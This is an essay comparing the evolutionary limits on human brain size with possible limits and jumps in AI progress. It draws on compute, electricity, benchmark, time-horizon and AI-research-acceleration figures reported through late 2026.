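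Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, question whether steady selection for larger brains drove their growth. They measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls and compared six models of how skull shape changed. For the main change in the braincase, random drift received 96 percent of the statistical support in our lineage, and steady selection received less than 4 percent. They suggest that brains grew when an older constraint was relaxed, for example when hunting and cooking eased the limit on energy.

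Their method penalises complicated models and had only five or six time points per lineage, so it could easily miss short bursts of selection. It also favoured a model of no lasting change in braincase size in our lineage, although braincases clearly grew between early *Homo* and later species. The idea of relaxed constraints is plausible, but these data do not rule out strong selection for larger brains.

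### Have human brains shrunk?

DeSilva and colleagues also reported that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago, 50 times faster than they had grown earlier. Their estimated rate implies a loss of about 11 percent. They proposed that as societies grew, people could rely more on each other's knowledge and on group decisions, and so needed less brain tissue. They compared this with ants, whose colonies can solve problems that no single ant can.

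In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that only 23 of the skulls came from the critical period, between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, while more than half of the sample dated from the last hundred years. Farming and large societies also arose at different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date makes little sense. When Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the skulls from each century, so that the recent ones would not dominate, they found no change in brain size in 300,000 years.

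DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They added skulls from the disputed period and removed a large collection of doubtful value. They also compared skulls from before the end of the last ice age with those of people today, a comparison that does not depend on when the change happened. The 136 older *Homo sapiens* skulls in their revised data average 1,458 cc, while people today average roughly 1,300 to 1,350 cc, so the loss is about 100 to 150 cc. Maciej Henneberg had found a loss of the same size in some 14,000 skulls.

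Whether human brains shrank depends largely on their average size today. Villmoare and Grabowski cited estimates of up to 1,460 cc, which would mean no loss. DeSilva's team rechecked the same sources and found no estimate above 1,392 cc. Brains therefore probably did shrink, but the date of 3,000 years ago rests on very few skulls. Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?* quotes both sides, and neither has changed its mind. In the same article, the anthropologist John Hawks says the samples contain too many men of European ancestry to show whether the trend was worldwide.

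Even if brains shrank, the cause may not have been genetic. Hawks says brains have grown again in industrialising countries over the last 150 years, probably because of better nutrition. Scientific American's *Human Brains May Be Getting Bigger* reports a steady increase in one Massachusetts community since the 1930s. Natural selection is far too slow to explain this growth, so a poor diet in early farming societies could explain some of the earlier loss. Smaller bodies explain little of the loss. DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that the 5 kilograms of body mass people lost would account for only 22 cc of brain volume.

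The loss would not have made people much less intelligent either. It is about one standard deviation of brain size, which corresponds to 3 or 4 IQ points if we go by the correlation between brain size and IQ in living people.

### What stopped the growth?

Mothers could not easily give birth to babies with much larger heads without a wider pelvis, which would make upright walking harder. But Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, doubts that birth set the limit, because the adult brain could grow larger without a radical change in development before birth. The extra growth would lengthen childhood, however, and more children would die before they could reproduce.

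According to an analysis Hofman cites, heat and energy supply alone would not stop the human brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size. The circulation could have evolved to carry more blood. But people would still have had to find more food, and the benefits of a larger brain could easily have been too small to justify the effort.

Harmful mutations are a different sort of brake. Suppose each child is born with an average of U new mutations that slightly impair the brain, and each one reduces its carrier's expected number of descendants by a fraction s. Selection removes these mutations as fast as they arise once the average person carries

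U / s

of them. If U is 0.5 and s is 0.005, everyone carries about 100. If life in a large society halves the harm that each mutation does to fitness, the number eventually doubles. Such mutations limit how well a brain works, but they don't explain why it stopped getting larger.

Wiring is more promising as an explanation. If every one of U units in a brain (here U is a number of units, not of mutations) had its own connection to every other, the number of connections would be

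C = U × (U − 1)

Connecting every unit in a brain to every other would take 999,000 connections for a thousand units and about four million for two thousand. No brain can sustain that growth, so larger brains connect each unit to a smaller share of the others. Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues, in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, found the same pattern among people. Larger human brains favour connections within each half of the brain over connections between the halves.

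As brains get bigger, wiring takes up a larger share of the space. White matter, the brain's long-distance fibres, fills 22 percent of a 100 cc monkey brain and about a third of a human brain. Hofman calculates that it would fill about half of a 3,000 cc primate brain. Signals in a bigger brain also have further to travel. Thicker fibres carry them faster, but Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40 percent.

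Making everything smaller would shorten the distances, but the thinnest fibres are already close to a physical limit. Nerve signals depend on ion channels, tiny gates in the cell membrane that sometimes open by accident. A thin fibre has so few of them that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

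In Hofman's model, a primate brain reaches its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cc, two to three times the present human size. In another model he describes, the best size is about twice the present one, and today's brain already achieves an estimated 70 to 80 percent of the best possible performance. Doubling its size would then improve performance by at most about 40 percent. Both models assume the present primate design. Elephant brains weigh more than 4 kilograms, so a brain larger than ours can function, though the elephant's cortex has far fewer neurons.

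Human brains stopped growing at less than half of Hofman's maximum, so wiring alone did not stop them. But wiring probably reduced what each extra gram of brain could do, while each gram still needed just as much food. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that he expected diminishing returns rather than a hard limit.

The fitness return on a larger brain may have fallen at the same time, because someone who can learn from a neighbour how to build a trap does not have to invent one. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues describe this possibility and a second one, that brains shrank as people selected against aggression and became tamer. Domesticated animals also have smaller brains than their wild relatives. DeSilva and colleagues think the taming would have happened much too early to explain a recent loss in brain size.

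Human brains therefore probably stopped growing because the benefits of a larger brain to a forager no longer outweighed the demands. Wiring reduced how much cognitive ability a larger brain added, and culture may have reduced how much that ability helped people survive and reproduce, while the demands of food and childhood stayed the same. On this account, greater intelligence was still physically possible.

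### If more intelligence is better, why did we not evolve it?

Anyone who hopes to improve the human brain with a drug or a genetic change has to explain why evolution hasn't already made the improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg turned this question into a test for proposed enhancements in *The Wisdom of Nature*, and updated it with van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). They think an enhancement is plausible if there is a good answer to the question, and they describe three kinds of answer.

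The trade-offs that limited human brain size have changed. A larger brain once increased the risk of starvation and of death in childbirth, but many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. The demands on the brain have also changed, since many people now have to concentrate on desk work all day and hunter-gatherers did not. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about drugs that let people sleep less. Nobody fully understands what sleep is for, so nobody can tell whether the old trade-off still applies.

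This answer fits AI very well. Brains stayed small because thinking competed with the body's other needs, and an AI model has no body to feed. Its developers face trade-offs too, but these depend on the price of chips and electricity.

Another answer is that evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, while people also value other things. Contraception is the clearest example. Many people want it, but natural selection was unlikely to produce an easy way to switch off reproduction at will. Intelligence is a less extreme example because it helps people survive, but it may still benefit them more than it helps them pass on their genes.

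AI developers select for ability much more directly than evolution does, since they can reward correct answers whether or not those answers help anything reproduce. But they also want models that are fast and cheap to run. If the models on sale stopped improving, it might be because customers did not want to pay for better ones, so the halt would be weak evidence about how intelligent a machine can become.

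The third answer is that evolution cannot make some improvements. No animal could grow a high-performance silicon chip, for example. Other improvements require several changes at once. A small appendix seems to become infected more easily than a large one, so selection may be unable to shrink it gradually, even if people would do better without one. Evolution may also need more time, since a slightly useful variant can take thousands of generations to spread.

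Engineers can abandon a design, as they did when transformers replaced LSTMs, but evolution has to work with neurons that took their basic form more than half a billion years ago. When the newest transistors measured 22 nanometres, Scientific American warned that a single stray atom could make a transistor unreliable at about 10 nanometres. Chipmakers have since changed the transistor's shape and built chips specifically for the arithmetic AI uses, and performance has kept rising.

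Bostrom and colleagues warn that this third answer fails if evolution could have reached the same result by another route. Evolution could not make chips, but it could presumably have made somewhat larger brains, so its inability to use silicon doesn't explain why human intelligence stopped where it did. The changed trade-offs explain that better, and they are also the stronger reason to doubt that AI will stop at the same point.

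### Which brakes does AI have?

| Brake | In brains | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | the head must fit through the pelvis | none |
| Slow maturation | the young may die before they reproduce | mostly absent, because developers save copies during training |
| Harmful mutations | new ones arise in every generation | none, because copies are exact |
| Communication | long, slow fibres fill the skull | chips have to exchange results |
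| Energy | food | electricity |
| Falling returns | extra ability adds few descendants | extra ability adds little revenue |
| Supplies with no close counterpart in brains | – | chips, memory, grid connections, text and investors' money |

Communication also constrains AI, but less than it constrains brains. The fastest signals cross the human cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre crosses a kilometre-wide data centre in 5 microseconds, but one H100 chip could do about five billion operations in that time, so waiting is still wasteful. Engineers therefore keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, a solution much like the brain's. They can also copy a model thousands of times, which they can't do with a brain, and run the copies on different parts of a problem. The copies need to exchange only their conclusions.

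The supply of AI chips is growing quickly, but more slowly than in 2023. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, largely because newer chips are better at it. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), which counts all chips sold up to mid-2026, Epoch expects this growth to slow as well. Memory is also scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*.

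Electricity could become the tighter limit. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. The International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects delays connecting new sites to the grid and thinks some planned projects will never go ahead.

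As a rough calculation, suppose AI facilities used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Under the projection, they would use about 490 in 2030, an increase of 37 percent a year. If chips also do twice as much work per unit of electricity every two years, total AI compute can grow about 1.9-fold a year. That is still very fast but slower than 2.5-fold, and growth would be slower still if AI used more than 100 terawatt-hours in 2025. Compute growth will therefore probably slow by 2030 unless power supplies exceed the projection or chip efficiency improves faster than assumed here.

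Human-written text is limited too. In 2024 Epoch researchers estimated the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3. If developers increase model size and data by the same factor, training on 20 times the text takes 400 times the compute. After that they need another source of data, such as practice problems with answers a computer can check.

Money may run short before any of these. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast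 or investors keep paying, so its compute growth could slow if investors lost confidence, even if every larger model were still clearly better.

Research itself may also need more and more money. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad uses these cases to argue against the idea that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate. They are weaker evidence for a plateau, because chips kept improving throughout those decades as companies spent more on research. Progress would stall only if spending stopped growing fast enough to offset the fall in productivity.

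### Three things people call a plateau

When people report that AI has levelled off, they may mean only that scores on a test have stopped rising. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. A later model can score at most 2.4 points higher, however much better it is at mathematics.

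The other two kinds of plateau concern ability itself. If we leave aside better algorithms,

gain in ability per year = gain per tenfold increase in compute × tenfold increases per year

Either factor can fall. When compute grows sixfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.3 years. When it grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years. Progress per year would then halve, even though each tenfold increase still helped exactly as much as before. (Sales of chips are only a rough guide to the compute that goes into any one model.)

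Falling returns would reduce the first factor, the gain from each tenfold increase. If power shortages have slowed the growth of inputs, progress can speed up again when new power stations open. If returns have fallen, more power stations will not help much, and developers will need better algorithms or new kinds of data. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from about 144 percent a quarter to 47 percent, but that doesn't show that returns on compute have fallen either. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

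### Is human level a natural stopping point?

The halt in brain growth is weak evidence that intelligence becomes much harder to increase at about our level, because the likely causes of the halt, such as food, childhood and how much ability helped a forager, do not depend on any special property of human-level thought. The argument that a model can't surpass the people whose text it learned from is also weak, since reinforcement learning does not need a human solution to copy. By late 2026 there was also direct evidence against such a limit.

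In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mathematicians had failed for 167 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code in the language Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

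Alpöge guided the approach, so a person and a model produced this result together. Other results involved less human help. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP the same month. This conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s. In December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. One of Anthropic's internal models found the argument and the company's researchers then confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

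Human ability is therefore not a ceiling for AI in mathematics. These proofs came from general language models and drew on many branches of mathematics, so they are much better evidence about intelligence than the victories of chess programs. But in mathematics, a computer can check every step. In medicine or politics, where reliable feedback is scarce, AI could stall near the level of the best people, or below it.

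To show a real plateau, researchers would need to find that each tenfold increase in compute improved performance less than the one before on tasks with no maximum score, such as ever longer projects. The pattern would have to appear at several companies, since one disappointing model may reflect a mistake in training. It would also have to persist when developers tried new algorithms and gave the models more time to think. Counting newly solved problems would not be enough because, as in Thorstad's pond, the easier ones go first, so the count could fall while the models kept improving.

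The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that AI is not leveling off. Compute was growing less than half as fast as in 2023, yet models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath and settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for generations. But outsiders can only estimate the compute behind these results, so they could easily miss the first signs of falling returns.

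## Does the step from apes to humans predict a jump in AI?

Some writers expect AI to leap ahead rather than level off, and their favourite precedent is our own lineage. About six million years ago, the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees were the same animals. One branch now fishes for termites, while the other has walked on the Moon. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, this transition is the usual evidence for expecting AI progress to be discontinuous. The argument runs as follows:

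1. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently, and their brains have much the same design, though ours are three or four times larger.
2. Human achievements are vastly greater.
3. A modest change in a mind can therefore produce a sudden, enormous gain in what it achieves.
4. A modest change to an AI model might do the same.

Almost everyone accepts the facts about apes, but people disagree about why the change from apes to humans was so abrupt and whether the same cause applies to AI. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that there will be a sudden jump in AI. He also inferred from brain growth that the returns to intelligence had not fallen steeply.

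Human brains are 3.5 times the size of ape brains. Training compute grew roughly 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which amounts to nearly seven 3.5-fold increases. (If model size is the better match for brain size, and training data grew in proportion, there were between three and four such increases.) The models improved enormously over that range, but no single step resembled the one from ape to human. Defenders of the argument can reply that the critical step is still ahead, so the cause of the human leap matters.

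### What evolution selected for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that found food, avoided leopards and won mates, not those that were good at science or technology. Small changes might have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but they would not have spread if they brought no extra offspring at the time. Once our ancestors' way of life began to reward toolmaking and teaching, selection strongly favoured those abilities and they improved quickly.

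AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along. If an easy change makes a model more useful, they have good reason to adopt it immediately, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow fairly smoothly.

Graphics chips show how a jump can appear in something nobody was aiming for. Their makers improved them steadily for video games, and then researchers found that they were also excellent for training neural networks. Their use in AI leapt suddenly, even though their speed at drawing pictures showed nothing unusual. Similarly, a human forager is better than a chimpanzee at finding food, but not thousands of times better.

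Christiano also argued that passing on knowledge helps the group much more than the individual who does it. Language is also hard to evolve because the first animal to speak gains little if no others understand.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed the post at length. They disagree more about what the world will look like before a superintelligent AI exists than about what such an AI could do.

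### Could developers overlook something too?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that developers would do so much better than evolution. He put the chance that they will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems at only about 30 percent, though he stressed that his numbers were rough. As a counterexample, he cited the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks.

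An idea that researchers overlook may have more effect when somebody finally tries it, because chips keep improving in the meantime. This applies only to ideas that, like the transformer, help more as compute grows. Suppose an idea's advantage is proportional to compute to the power of 0.25, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After five years, compute is about 98 times greater, and the jump from adopting the idea is about three times as large as it would have been at the start.

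Developers may also train models for the wrong skills. They train on what they can measure and hope the skills carry over to other work. An important ability could therefore remain weak for years because no test measures it, much as toolmaking remained weak in apes.

Ngo's other objection is that human progress might not have been smooth even if selection had been better directed. Culture may be nearly useless below some threshold of copying accuracy. Ngo assigned a 40 percent probability to this explanation of why other animals lack advanced culture, 45 percent to Christiano's, and 15 percent to cultural skills being too complicated to evolve easily. If the threshold explanation is right, even someone who bred monkeys for progress towards civilisation might see little for a long time and then a great deal at once.

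Ngo is right that whole research fields can miss good ideas, but thousands of people now look for ways to improve AI models, and they can test many ideas on small models with little compute. In 2024 and 2025, developers greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning, a simple and powerful method that they had previously used much less in language models. Greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress became somewhat faster but included no very large jumps, even though several companies had also trained models with far more compute than GPT-4. This one case can't rule out a bigger surprise later, but it matches what Christiano would have expected.

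### The bottleneck that culture removed

Pope, who compared human culture to training one model on another's output, has a more specific explanation of the human leap. Lifetime learning was much faster than genetic evolution, but before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Only changes in its genes carried over to the next generation.

He estimates how much learning was lost because it wasn't passed on. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while genetic evolution takes one step per generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that amounts to about 120,000 updates per generation. Progress could therefore speed up about 100,000-fold once some knowledge survived, without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

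To repeat what happened in human evolution, an AI developer would have to train a vast number of models, delete each one and keep only a slight change to the design. Developers instead put most of their training compute into a few large models and keep the results. Pope concludes that they have no comparable untapped source of progress, so the human leap is not evidence that AI will make one.

The 100,000-fold figure assumes that one update in a brain is worth about as much as one step of evolution, which nobody can check. AI also has a smaller version of the same bottleneck, because a model that solves a problem for a customer usually retains nothing after the conversation. Progress might speed up if developers found a reliable way to preserve what models learn while working. But developers can already save models' notes and train new models on successful work, and the computing they do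 for customers is far less than a billion times the computing they use for training.

Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast in other ways, if AI systems do AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did, and argues that evidence about them has to come from AI, since neither happened in human evolution.

### Three leaps in one

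The comparison with chimpanzees combines three differences. An individual human is cleverer than a chimpanzee, humans inherit the knowledge of many generations, and there are about eight billion of us against a few hundred thousand of them. As a rough model, multiply the three:

total gain = individual ability × cumulative culture × population

Suppose humanity achieves a billion times as much as chimpanzees do, and AI developers need two years to improve a single model by as much as individuals improved between apes and humans. Both numbers are invented to illustrate how much the forecast depends on whether we attribute humanity's greater achievements to individual improvement or to something else.

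| View of the human leap | Individual ability | Culture | Population | Yearly gain in one AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly better brains | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000-fold |
| Equal credit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 32-fold |
| Mostly culture and numbers | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 3-fold |

The total is the same in every row, but only the top row predicts an overwhelming jump from improving a single model. Language models already have much of the gain from culture because they learn from human writing. Running more copies of a model corresponds to population growth, and developers can run only as many as their chips allow. If the capacity to run AI agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about four and a half years, which is very fast but would give people some warning.

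Human history fits the lower rows better. People had brains as large as ours long before they farmed or built cities, so better brains cannot explain most of what humanity has achieved since. But the three factors are connected. A slight improvement in copying may have taken our ancestors past the threshold for cumulative culture, which then produced the food for a larger population. One could therefore credit the entire leap to that slight improvement. AI could still jump if a similar threshold lies ahead, and the most obvious candidate is AI that speeds up AI research.

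### How long a task can AI finish?

If AI were repeating the ape-to-human step, its measured abilities should at some point rise far above their earlier trend. The nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

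Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that this horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. At the old rate the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year, and at the 2025 rate 6.5-fold. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for later models, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
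|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

At face value, the longest horizon rose 3.6-fold in about five months, much faster than in 2025. Cotra, who made the evolution anchor estimate, had predicted in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative. But she noted that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take people. The intervals in the table are too wide to distinguish a jump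 from a somewhat faster trend.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. On tasks that a computer can check, ability was still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse when tasks required judgement. They designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

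### Has progress sped up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. Anthropic has its own version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team estimated scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

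Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. With only Anthropic's public models, one can also argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

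*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

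Researchers would have to work much faster than before to double overall progress, because better algorithms also require experiments, which use compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

She estimates that algorithmic progress must be two to three times faster than before. If compute is unchanged, labour must then increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is fast, and Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12. But if labour's exponent in the formula were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the four-to-ninefold increase would shrink to about three- to fivefold.

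More direct evidence suggests a smaller effect, although it measures different things. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in the code Anthropic merges each day implies that coding agents at least double a researcher's output. His argument assumes the code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot with a single task. It compared two AI models released in the same year, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

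### Steady growth, faster growth or a break?

AI progress up to late 2026 looks most like faster growth. Task lengths and index scores have both outpaced their earlier trends, but neither shows the clear break that the comparison with apes suggests. In June, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 as roughly on trend. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

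Revenue is closer to what Christiano meant by usefulness, and it has been less regular. Fortune's figures imply that Anthropic's revenue grew by an average of about 84 percent a quarter over the two quarters to March 2026, before growth sped up and then slowed. The slowdown came while the company's index scores were rising unusually fast. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips are available to serve customers, so this is weak evidence about ability.

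Models perform less impressively on real work than on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that models can complete, as inferred from index scores, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam reports that the gap is growing, though some gap is unsurprising because real projects are messier than test problems.

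Christiano's side can point out that AI became commercially valuable long before it could replace a researcher, and that its usefulness has grown through many improvements rather than one. Their opponents can point to the acceleration. Models may also lack only a few abilities, such as research judgement, and adding those to systems that already know so much mathematics and programming could have a sudden effect. Ngo's concern about neglected abilities applies here, because judgement is hard to test and therefore hard to train.

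A jump could also come from the feedback loop that Pope allowed for. Suppose AI ability takes 12 months to double, and each doubling speeds up research enough to make the next one take 20 percent less time. The next doublings take 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and the total for any number of doublings is less than

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If each doubling of AI ability took less time than the last, something would stop the acceleration long before ability became infinite, but progress could become extremely fast first. If new ideas get harder to find just as quickly as AI speeds up the search, every doubling takes 12 months and growth remains exponential. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But about one year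 of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to show whether doubling times will keep getting shorter.
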